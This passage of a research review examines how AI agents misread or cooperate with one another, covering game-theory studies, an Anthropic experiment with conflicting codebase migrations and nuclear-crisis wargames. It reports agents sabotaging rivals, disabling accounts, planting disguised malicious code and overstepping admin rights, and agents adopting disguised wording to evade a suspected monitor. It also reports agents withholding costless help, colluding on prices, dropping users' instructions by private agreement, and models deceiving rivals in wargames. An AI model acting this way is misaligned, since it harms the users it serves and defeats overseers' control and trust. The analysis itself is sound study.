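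A meaningless message can reduce cooperation. Two cooperative Mistral agents cooperated 95% of the time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, but only 59% of the time when the program replaced their messages with random numbers. The prompt told the agents to output only their choice, so it is unclear whether they interpreted the numbers as a bad sign or were confused by them.

### Two fair ways to share a gain

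Agents that understand each other's words may still disagree about what a cooperative partner should do. Suppose that agents for two companies can save money if they choose the same delivery schedule. These are the savings, the first company's first:

| | Second chooses weekly | Second chooses daily |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses weekly** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses daily** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

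An agent that wants the largest total saving prefers weekly deliveries, which save 5 in total rather than 4. An agent that wants the worse-off company to do as well as possible prefers daily ones, which save that company 2 rather than 1. An agent that wants the largest product of the two savings prefers to toss a coin between the two schedules. The companies would then save 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5 rather than the 4 that either schedule gives. All three standards are impartial, in that swapping the companies' names would not change the result.

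Now suppose that the first company's agent cares about the worse-off company and the second's cares about the total. The first chooses daily, offering to accept 2 when it could have had 4. The second chooses weekly, offering to accept 1 when it could have had 2. Neither company saves anything, and to each agent, the other seems to be refusing a generous offer.

The payoffs come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), in which Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues trained simple agents, not language models, to play this game repeatedly. In games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In bargaining games like this one, they did slightly worse with partners that shared their standard of fairness and much worse with partners that had a different one.

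In a second game, some agents also punished their partners for following a different standard of fairness. Two players move around a grid collecting coins. They must reach a "cooperation" coin together to collect it, and one of them gains more from it. Each "disagreement" coin belongs to one player, who can take it alone. The players get the highest combined total by always taking the cooperation coins. Under a standard that also counts inequality, the player who gains less may sometimes take a disagreement coin.

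These agents work out the best joint plan by their own standard and punish any departures they detect. When the disadvantaged player took a coin that its own standard allowed, an agent with a different standard could classify this as defection and retaliate. Here too, an explanation was missing, because the agent could represent a partner that followed its plan or one that cheated, but not one that followed another fair plan.

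Stastny and colleagues added the missing explanation by giving an agent a list of several acceptable standards. When its partner departs from the plan, the agent first checks whether the move fits another standard on the list. If it does, the agent picks a standard again at random. It punishes only moves that fit none of the standards. Agents could then coordinate as long as their lists shared at least one standard.

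A flexible agent can get a worse deal, though. If the first company's agent accepts either schedule and the second's insists on daily deliveries, they will end up with daily ones, and the first company will save 2 when it might have saved 4. A selfish partner could insist on whichever fair standard suits it best. The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs exactly. Without that knowledge, an agent would find it harder to tell a partner with different principles from one that was exploiting it.

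### When the reply comes late

Delay can make an agent misread its partner's response. The earlier case, in which an agent mistook late retaliation for patience, comes from *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*. The paper uses a continuous prisoner's dilemma in which two agents play for 60 seconds, choosing every second whether to cooperate or defect, with the usual payoffs. A change of move takes effect, and becomes visible to the partner, only after a fixed delay.

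Suppose each agent's decisions take 5 seconds to reach the other. Agent A decides to defect at second 10 and to cooperate again at second 12. Agent B sees the defection at second 15 and retaliates at once. The retaliation reaches A at second 20, eight seconds after A decided to stop defecting. If A forgets the delay, B seems to be attacking a partner that has already gone back to cooperating.

A longer delay can hide the cause completely, because each agent saw only the last 15 seconds of changes. With a delay of 20 seconds, A's defection takes effect at second 30 and B's retaliation at second 50. By then, A's record goes back only to second 35, so it includes the retaliation but not the defection that caused it.

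For both GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell sharply at delays of 5 to 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 to 20 seconds. Exploitation, in which one agent defected while the other cooperated, rose and then fell, while mutual defection barely changed. The U-shape in cooperation suggests that this kind of confusion was not the main problem, since it should have done the most harm at the longest delays.

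According to the researchers, this happens because delay makes defection more tempting but also slows the retaliation that drives chains of exploitation. At moderate delays, the temptation is already strong and retaliation is still quick enough to keep a chain going, but at long delays the chains become less frequent.

Simulated players produced a similar U shape when they usually copied their partner's last visible move and otherwise defected with a probability that rose with the delay. These players hold no beliefs about each other, so the pattern can arise without misreading, although individual agents did misread late replies.

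The short games may also partly explain the recovery at long delays. With a 20-second delay, an agent that defects at second 10 sees the retaliation at second 50, and any response to that would arrive after the game ended. There were only ten trials for each delay, and all the agents had the same agreeable, careless and anxious personality, so other agents might respond differently.

### Free help that does not come

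Silence is harder still to interpret, because the waiting agent has no act to examine. Even a well-meaning partner may decline to help when helping has a downside for it, so silence is stronger evidence of unwillingness or a mistake when there is no downside.

Suppose an agent asks for a file that its partner could copy at no cost, and gets no answer. It might reason with these illustrative numbers:

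| Partner | Prior | Chance of silence | Belief after one silence | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and able | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Willing but error-prone | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Unwilling | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

A mistake is the most likely explanation after one silence, but unwillingness becomes the most likely after two. If helping were burdensome, the chances of silence might be 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and one silence would raise the probability of unwillingness only from 0.10 to 0.16.

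In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut tested whether LLM agents help others when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Senders kept a copy of whatever they shared, and a public directory showed who had what. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Agents that always asked, shared and submitted promptly would complete about 204 tasks.

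To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent out every necessary request, and the agents decided whether to share. In the other, the system answered every request, and the agents only had to ask for the right information. In both, the agents still submitted their own finished tasks. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of the 204:

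| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work almost perfectly when it didn't depend on other copies of o3 to share. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at asking and submitting. An agent waiting for an answer could hardly have told the two apart, because with nothing automated, o3 answered 60.1% of requests and Flash 65.9%. When the system wrote the requests, Flash's rate rose to 93.8%, while o3's barely changed, at 61.7%. Many of Flash's failures to answer were therefore probably due more to how the agents asked than to unwillingness.

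The agents' private notes suggest why o3 held back. A keyword search found talk of withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first in 39.3% of o3's notes and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sharing "so I can retain what I need". It was treating help as a trade, although it would have lost nothing by sharing. A partner that took its silence for hostility would have been right that the agent was withholding on purpose, but wrong about the motive.

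Offering o3 agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared raised their output from 34 tasks to 100, which fits the idea that they had been unwilling to share. But telling them the best procedure (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit when ready) also raised their output, by 83%, so some may not have understood what cooperating required.

Withheld or delayed help probably explains only part of the shortfall with automated requests, though Yadav and colleagues attribute all of it to that. o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests when nothing was automated and 76.5% when the system sent them automatically, and its output fell by two-thirds. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks it was ready to finish, down from 95%, possibly because the automatic requests overwhelmed it. o3 likewise submitted only 43% of its finished tasks when requests were automated, but all of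 them when the system handled replies.

An agent waiting for help cannot automate its partner, but it can ask again and name the exact piece it needs. Flash's results suggest a clearer request would often have been enough. If the partner has received a clear request and has had a turn to answer but still does not, its silence is much better evidence that it is unwilling.

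## Agents with incompatible instructions in one codebase

An agent has more reason to suspect an enemy when its own work keeps disappearing than when it waits in vain for help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when the company, which makes the Claude models, put three copies of a model in this position.

The copies shared a backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) written in Python. It ran on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and each agent worked from a separate virtual machine through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The researchers told one agent to move the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At the start, none of them knew the others existed. The researchers watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

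Only one new version could replace the Python backend, so an agent that finished its job would undo the work of the other two, even though no agent had orders to obstruct anyone.

### From overwritten work to sabotage

The agents soon noticed the interference. Anthropic reports that all the models it tested quickly assumed that others were impeding them on purpose. As with the reverted edit discussed earlier, they missed the more ordinary explanation that another agent was carrying out its own instructions.

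Agents can do each other a lot of harm in this way. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests. An agent whose jobs kept failing might have suspected an attack, though the others were only trying to run their own jobs.

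In the codebase, the agents protected their own versions and undermined the others'. One Mythos Preview agent raised the possibility of an "infinite deploy war", in which each agent would keep redeploying its own version until nobody could use the live system. It considered using its administrator rights to lock the others out, but called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues".

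Many agents went ahead, disabling rivals' accounts and running scripts that kept shutting down rivals' programs. Some planted self-copying malicious code, and some disguised such code as another agent's work. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to pass off its Rust program as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would leave it alone.

Disguises like these make intent harder to infer. If the Go agent plants code that seems to come from the TypeScript agent, the Rust agent may retaliate against the wrong agent. Better reasoning about motives would not help much, because the evidence is false.

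### How the episodes ended

Anthropic counts an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, for example by removing their access to the machine. It counts an episode as settled by passivity if all agents but one gave up, and as a truce if all three agreed on how to resolve the conflict. Some episodes were never settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended within two hours, while dozens with the two older models were unresolved at the time limit.

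A quick settlement isn't necessarily a peaceful one, since a lockout can end a conflict in minutes. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks may just resort to force sooner. It writes that Mythos models "often" locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively, but in its chart of settlement times it reports this only in "some runs" with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and it gives no count. It doesn't describe the same pattern in Opus 4.8, so the behavior may not extend to all the newer models.

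The 98% therefore measures how episodes ended, not how the agents behaved before then. Suppose one agent disables the other two agents' accounts, controls the codebase for an hour, then restores access and apologises. If the others accept, the episode counts as a truce, just as it would if all three had agreed before anyone did any damage. The terms may also differ, because an agent that has just regained access knows it could lose it again and may accept a deal it would otherwise have refused.

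Even so, the reversals are evidence of restraint. An agent that has locked out its rivals can finish its migration undisturbed, and letting them back in puts the migration at risk. An agent pursuing only its own task would have had little reason to take that risk.

It might have had a reason if it suspected a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, notes that the model sometimes considers that it may be in a test or under grading, and doesn't always put this into words. Anthropic does not report whether such thoughts contributed to the truces.

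### What ended the fighting

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an independent commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers gave the agents no ready-made way to communicate. The agents instead wrote to each other through the codebase, in text files and in commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to their changes.

Anthropic found that in the episodes that ended well, agents came to attribute the interference to "conflicting directives rather than hostility". Many then apologised, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had behaved badly, and admitted to running a disguised program in the background.

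These steps could each have helped differently. Explaining the clash tells the other agents the motive they had overlooked. Removing malicious code stops the damage, and is more persuasive than an apology alone because the agent gives up an advantage. A human can choose the backend's language, which none of the agents had the authority to do. Anthropic doesn't report how often each step occurred or test the steps separately, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

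In the confession, an agent also notices its own offence, which contrite tit-for-tat requires. Copies of Opus 4.8 had failed to make peace in the apology experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, but they had only one move left to play there. In the codebase they had hours, and could check whether a rival had really removed its code.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 behaved worst. Anthropic says this happened because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do, and so kept escalating to follow their own instructions.

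### Peace at the users' expense

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by agreeing to compare how well the application performed in each language and keep the best version. In one case, the Rust agent proposed this contest because it expected Rust to win, and in its reasoning called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to be seen choosing measurements that favored Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and handed over the codebase.

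The other agents may have been too trusting, or they may have seen that the contest favoured Rust and accepted it to avoid more fighting. The Rust agent had chosen a reasonable measure because it favoured Rust, much as a bargainer insists on whichever fair standard suits them best.

The tournament also decided a question that the users should have decided. The user who asked for Go may have done so because all of the company's programmers know it, and speed may have mattered little. A performance test does not measure what programmers know. *The Agents Called a Truce* stresses that the agents, by agreeing among themselves, dropped two of the three users' instructions. The instructions were incompatible, so any outcome would have disappointed someone, but asking a human would have let people with authority over the backend choose.

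Agents can also be too quick to make agreements that harm outsiders. When Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that training must avoid both problems. Developers want agents that stick to their assigned goals when a group tries to draw them away, but not so firmly that they take extreme action against anyone in the way. Anderson thinks researchers are far from knowing how to train such agents.

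The commentary recommends controls that the agents cannot change: no administrator rights, an automatic stop when they keep overwriting each other, and someone else to judge whether a task is complete. Without administrator rights, the agents could not have disabled each other's accounts. They could still have overwritten each other's deployments indefinitely, so the automatic stop would also be needed.

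### Did the agents misread each other?

The agents' original intent is unusually clear here because the researchers wrote the instructions. Each agent began by trying to complete its own migration and did not know that it had rivals, so an agent that blamed the first overwrite on sabotage misread it. The suspicion of sabotage soon became accurate, because an agent that disabled another's account was obstructing it on purpose. The word "paranoid" in the headline of TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026) therefore fits the start of an episode better than what followed.

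It is less certain what the agents believed. Anthropic does not explain how it determined that agents assumed deliberate obstruction, or how many did. An agent might have thought that its rival wanted to wreck its work, or it might have thought that its rival was knowingly overwriting the work to finish its own job, which is not far from the truth.

At least one agent seems to have known what its rival was doing and attacked anyway. The Opus 4.6 agent could plan to disguise its program as the TypeScript version only because it had worked out that another agent was building one. Likewise, the Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out while describing them as colleagues.

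The hardest claim to establish is that the belief in malice changed the agents' behaviour. Agents that recognised the clash of instructions often stopped fighting, which fits the idea that the misreading had kept the fight going. But a more capable model might be better at both working out what its rivals want and restraining itself. An agent might also decide to make peace first and describe its rivals more kindly afterwards.

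Researchers could test the role of misreading directly by telling some groups of agents about the other agents and their instructions from the start. If those groups fought just as much, the clash of goals would be enough to explain the conflict. Anthropic reports no such condition. Researchers could also give the agents compatible tasks, such as moving separate parts of the backend to the same language, and have one overwrite another's work by accident. A fight would then be much easier to attribute to misreading, because the agents' goals would not clash.

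The closest comparison is an experiment in which Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based game. These agents shared a goal, knew about each other and had a forum for messages. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 coordinated badly here too, though Anthropic mentions no sabotage. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because the agents avoided editing each other's files. The shared goal, the forum or the agents' knowledge of each other could have prevented sabotage, but the experiment didn't test these factors separately.

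### What a false belief in malice could add

A simple calculation shows when such a belief would matter. Suppose that winning control of the codebase is worth 1 to an agent. Locking out its rivals gives it a 0.4 chance of winning. A fair contest gives it a chance of one-third, but only if the rivals are honest, because malicious ones would ignore the result. Let m be the probability that the agent assigns to malice, and c the cost it places on harming the others' work. It does better to negotiate if

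(1 − m)/3 > 0.4 − c

With c = 0.2, the agent negotiates as long as m is below 0.4. If it wrongly puts the probability of malice at 0.9, it locks the others out, but it would have negotiated if it had understood them. With c = 0, it locks them out whatever it believes, because 0.4 is more than one-third. A false belief in malice therefore has the most effect on an agent that is somewhat reluctant to do harm.

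An agent that believes its rivals are attackers may also be less reluctant to lock them out. The Mythos Preview agent hesitated because a lockout might hurt real colleagues. In both cases, telling agents about each other should help those that care about the harm they do, but agents that don't care would need limits on what they can do.

### An accidental fight over shared files

Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the codebase experiment, but doesn't identify the incident. Two months earlier, its system card for Mythos 5 had described a similar but unplanned conflict.

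The agents in that case were solving maths problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many shut down the other agents' processes and tried to protect their own. They gave processes misleading names, launched decoys and wrote scripts to shut down duplicates.

One agent solving a maths problem does not prevent another from solving one, so these agents' goals did not conflict, unlike those of the agents in the codebase. They did compete for files and requests, but giving each agent its own folder and a fair share of the requests would have removed most of that conflict.

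Some agents also mistook the effects of a crowded workspace for a safety control. They concluded that an automatic filter was scanning their reasoning and shutting down their processes because of certain keywords, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This mistake led to concealment even though it did not involve attributing hostile intent. Someone who saw only the disguised wording could easily have taken it for a plan to escape human oversight.

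This case is some evidence that an agent can sabotage others without believing they are malicious rivals. Anderson suggests another cause, which he calls overeagerness. As developers train agents harder to complete tasks, small mistakes in how people set up those tasks may lead to surprising conflicts, even among agents that are supposed to cooperate. The system card offers some support for this, reporting that Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. Readings of its internal activity sometimes indicated that it knew it was overstepping. An agent with this tendency could do serious damage to another agent without ever considering it an enemy.

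Anthropic calls such fights "very rare" and found only this one when it monitored most of the model's internal use. Fights may be rare largely because agents seldom shared a workspace, and an agent working alone has no other agent to fight. When Anthropic did find a fight, many agents had joined in. A better measure would be the proportion of shared workspaces in which agents fight.

### How far the results carry over

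The codebase experiment also does not measure how often agents elsewhere would face the scenario it tested. The researchers deliberately assigned incompatible tasks and gave the agents administrator rights, a combination that *The Agents Called a Truce* describes as rare in normal use. The 120 episodes per model give a fairly precise picture of that one scenario.

Anthropic also designed the test, ran it on its own models and classified the outcomes. It published the results in a blog post without a formal paper or code, so they are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate the sabotage, which reflects badly on the company. The improvement from older to newer models is more flattering and depends on what Anthropic chose to count as a truce. The company has since released Mythos 5.2 (reviewed by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), so the results may not describe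 its latest models.

Every group consisted of three copies of the same model, and copies tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. When one Mythos 5 agent is ready to make peace, the other two probably are too, which may account for part of the 98%. A mixed group would not have this advantage. If a Mythos 5 agent gave two Sonnet 4.6 agents their access back and apologised, they might use the opportunity to lock it out.

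## Misperception in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set different models against each other and asked each one, every turn, what it expected its rival to do, whereas the codebase experiment pitted copies of one model against each other and observers had to guess what each believed about its rivals. In Payne's simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

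One state, Alpha, has better technology and more nuclear warheads, while the other, Beta, has the larger army. Each turn, both leaders choose from 30 actions that range from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Payne gives every action a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models are given only descriptions of the actions. The side whose action has the higher number gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a side with a large enough lead wins the game.

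A turn has four steps:

1. **Reflection.** The model judges whether its rival's signals match its actions, whether the rival follows through on threats, and how well each side reads the other.
2. **Forecast.** It predicts the rival's next action and rates the risk of a miscalculation.
3. **Signal.** It publicly announces what it intends to do, and can add a conditional threat.
4. **Action.** It privately chooses what to do, which need not match the signal.

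Both sides complete all four steps before either sees what the other has done. According to Payne's description of the procedure, a model sees its rival's signal only on the next turn, together with the action it accompanied. The signal therefore arrives too late to reassure the rival about the move it announces and can only affect how the rival judges later moves.

### Accidents that nobody explained

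Payne added execution errors to the game. When a model chooses a nuclear-level action, there is a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation replaces it with an action one to three steps higher. The mildest nuclear-level action is announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". The side that had the accident is told that it was one, but its rival sees only the harsher action.

Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The affected models were prompted to consider telling their rivals about the accident, but none did, so the simulation can't show whether a rival would have believed the explanation. Some models planned to exploit the confusion instead. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident had opened a "'madman' window", since its rival might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude saw its accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear move. In the codebase, many agents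 did explain themselves, but they were not competing for territory that one side could gain only if the other lost it.

The rivals treated accidents as deliberate. After one accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". After another, Gemini concluded that Claude was willing to "shatter international norms". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute behavior to character and overlook circumstances.

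However, the models may have been reasonable to assume that overshoots were deliberate. Payne's figures imply that a model's action went at least 50 points beyond its signal on roughly 105 occasions. If these include all 46 accidents, accidents account for 44% of them. If Payne compared signals only with the actions the models chose, the accidents are additional and make up about 30% of the combined total. Either way, most of these overshoots were deliberate. Gemini also based its verdict on Claude having exceeded its signals in four of the last five turns, which is too often for accidents alone. Even so, a careful reasoner would have considered the possibility of an accident, and the assessments that Payne quotes don't mention it.

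### How well the models predicted each other

The table combines Payne's results on forecasts and signals. A positive bias means that rivals acted more aggressively than the model had predicted.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, in points | 97 | 85 | 149 |
| Average bias, in points | +43 | −6 | −55 |
| Average error when it underestimated its rival | 135 | 172 | 179 |
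| Forecasts within 50 points | 59% | 66% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 11% | 6% | 8% |
| Own actions that matched its signal | 75.3% | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Own actions above its signal | 9.9% | 17.8% | 24.2% |
| Own actions below its signal | 14.8% | 10.5% | 25.8% |

Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Of these three models, only Gemini overestimated its rivals' aggression by much on average. GPT-5.2 underestimated it, and Claude had almost no bias. These forecasts cover a rival's actions but not its motives, so a model could correctly predict an attack and still mistake a frightened rival for a greedy one.

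In at least one game, GPT-5.2 also read Claude's motives charitably, attributing its habit of going further than it had signalled to "poor self-calibration". Payne interprets this habit as a deliberate strategy. If he is right, GPT-5.2 mistook deception for incompetence, the reverse of the error Jervis thought common.

Payne's scale makes the models look more accurate and more honest in the early stages of a crisis than they were. He counts a signal as matched if the action falls within 50 points of it, and the milder actions sit close together. A formal protest scores 3 and a border incursion scores 50, so a model that signals a protest and then sends troops across the border counts as having matched its signal. Near the top of the scale, a single step can be worth more than 100 points and count as a miss. GPT-5.2's average error is probably also lower because of its game against itself,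 which lasted 40 turns and supplied 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts, and in which neither copy went beyond the mildest nuclear action.

Claude's signals seemed to become less reliable as the stakes rose. They matched 84% of its actions below 200 points. But Claude went beyond what it had announced in 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 points, and in 60% of those above 500. Payne infers that Claude built up trust when little was at stake and abused it later. Some of this pattern comes from sorting the results by the size of the action, because an action that overshoots its signal is more likely to land in a higher group. Rivals still rated Claude's signals "highly credible" in 51% of their assessments and "not credible" in only 8%.

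### GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint, kept to it, and lost all four of its games against the other models. Its rivals correctly concluded that it would not hit back hard, so they pressed on, much as the deterrence model predicts when a determined opponent is offered concessions.

GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 points without a deadline to 900 with one, and rivals that relied on its earlier conduct did worse as a result.

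Payne's main example is a 20-turn game against Gemini, in which each side believes that defeat will mean the overthrow of its government. By his account, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns threatening more than it carried out. These were its last three turns:

| Turn | Signal | Choice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Deploy tactical nuclear weapons (175) | The same | The same |
| 18 | Nuclear threat (350) | Major conventional attack (80) | The same |
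| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | The same | All-out nuclear war (1,000), by accident |

Before turn 19, Gemini pointed to GPT-5.2's "say-do" gaps and predicted an all-out conventional attack, worth 100 points. GPT-5.2 chose an action worth 725 points, and what happened was worth 1,000.

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized this reputation", but there is little evidence of a plan. GPT-5.2's signal on the last turn matched its choice exactly. The reasoning Payne quotes is about the approaching deadline and the territory GPT-5.2 had lost, and doesn't mention what Gemini expected. Payne allows that the surprise may have been a by-product of the deadline. The earlier restraint would count as false cooperation only if GPT-5.2 had shown it to prepare the strike.

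The accident also hid GPT-5.2's attempt to limit its attack. GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as confined to military targets in the disputed territory, but Gemini would have seen an attack on its capital and cities. Several of Payne's own footnotes also mistakenly list all-out war as the action GPT-5.2 chose.

Claude made a similar mistake in a 12-turn game. On turn 11, with a commanding lead, it took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's major cities, and won. Claude and Gemini had both attributed GPT-5.2's restraint to its character, but the number of turns left may have explained it better.

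### Concessions, threats and credibility

Eight of the 30 actions are concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which models did 45 times (6.9% of cases). The simulation therefore offers no evidence about how a rival would have read a concession.

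The rules explain much of the models' refusal to concede. The side with the higher action takes territory, so a leader that concedes loses ground at once. The game also has no equivalent of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Some scenarios add further pressure, and one tells the leader that backing down will cause a cascade of defections among its allies. A model that trusted its rival completely would still have had no reason to concede, and could have gained territory by attacking, so its refusal to concede is poor evidence of suspicion.

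The closest thing to a friendly exchange came in a scenario whose briefing warns each leader that the other is preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Playing against Gemini, Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions because it thought the intelligence might be wrong. On turn 4 it de-escalated, writing that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to attack, as in Jervis's spiral model. Gemini responded to Claude's patience by de-escalating too. Claude then exploited Gemini's restraint by gradually building up an advantage, and won.

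In a game between Gemini and GPT-5.2 with the same briefing, GPT-5.2 signalled a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while its actual attacks grew. Gemini decided that the warnings were cover for a first strike and launched an all-out nuclear war on turn 4. This was the only time any model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war.

Payne concludes that threats more often provoke escalation than compliance. He counted 285 conditional threats, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 77 (27%). In the other 208 cases, the rival either escalated or carried on as before, and he doesn't separate the two. He also doesn't say how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened. If that was also about 27%, the threats made no difference. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to carry them out, so the result mainly shows how rivals treated one model's threats.

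His claim that high mutual credibility speeds up conflict is weaker still, since it rests on the three games in which a model played itself:

| Pairing | Credibility ratings | First nuclear-level action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Only the Claude game fits the claim. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and stayed at a low level of escalation for 40 turns. The pair with the least credibility was the first to take a nuclear-level action. The three games also used different scenarios. The games do show that a side can believe a threat and still escalate.

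### Suspicion built into the set-up

With 21 games, each pair of models played any one scenario about once. The 329 turns are not independent observations, because each depends on the turns before it. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. He acknowledges the small sample and the overlap between deadlines and scenarios.

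The briefings also encouraged suspicion before either side had moved. Alpha's intelligence report calls Beta's leader erratic and prone to dramatic gestures, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. On the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that Gemini's leadership profile suggested "erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance". This repeats the briefing almost word for word, though Payne lists it among several judgements that "emerged organically". Payne had each model play both states and found that their styles persisted. This shows that the models differ, but not that they would have distrusted each other without the briefing.

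Every turn, the prompts asked the model whether its rival's signals were honest. Being asked so often may lead a model to look for deceit. Claude Sonnet 4 also saw a hidden meaning in repeated rules in Long and Teplica's public goods experiments. Payne ran no games without the honesty questions, so their effect is unknown.

Payne's memory rule is the most serious problem. Each model receives its rival's last five signals and actions, with labels such as "MAJOR ESCALATION beyond signal". A second list keeps any nuclear-level action that went far beyond what the rival had signalled. Each entry loses about 15% of its remaining weight per turn, so roughly a fifth is left after ten turns. Payne intended this to imitate how people remember intense events. The simulation keeps no matching list of times when a rival showed unexpected restraint.

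The heading of the second list describes its entries as "significant past deceptions". An accident that pushed an action far enough beyond its signal would also appear on this list, because the simulation records only the final action. A model that treated an accident as deliberate may just have accepted the description in its prompt. This possibility weakens Payne's suggestion that the models reproduced a human bias by themselves.

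A fairer test would use neutral briefings and a plain record of signals and actions. In half the games, the simulation itself could notify the rival when an action was an accident. If rivals retaliated just as hard in those games as in the others, misreading would not be the cause.

### Earlier wargames

Researchers had seen models escalate in simulated conflicts before. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for different nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first, although peaceful actions were more common overall and nuclear attacks were rare. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making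 Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted with details of the scenario. Payne objects that this earlier work mostly used single decisions or simple payoffs, which leave no room for a reputation to develop.

### The same models under other framings

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts and asked them to advise a named, real nuclear-armed state. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options randomly reordered each time. All eight chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers and to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%. Each answer was a single multiple-choice decision with no rival to respond, so the results show how readily a model escalates but not how it interprets an opponent's actions.

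Three of the eight models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons more often when given added sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. The rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, and did not change significantly for the other five. The choice of country had a larger effect, with an average rate of about 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

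The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% of the prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's games are a different task, but a single game between two such models could easily have ended differently.

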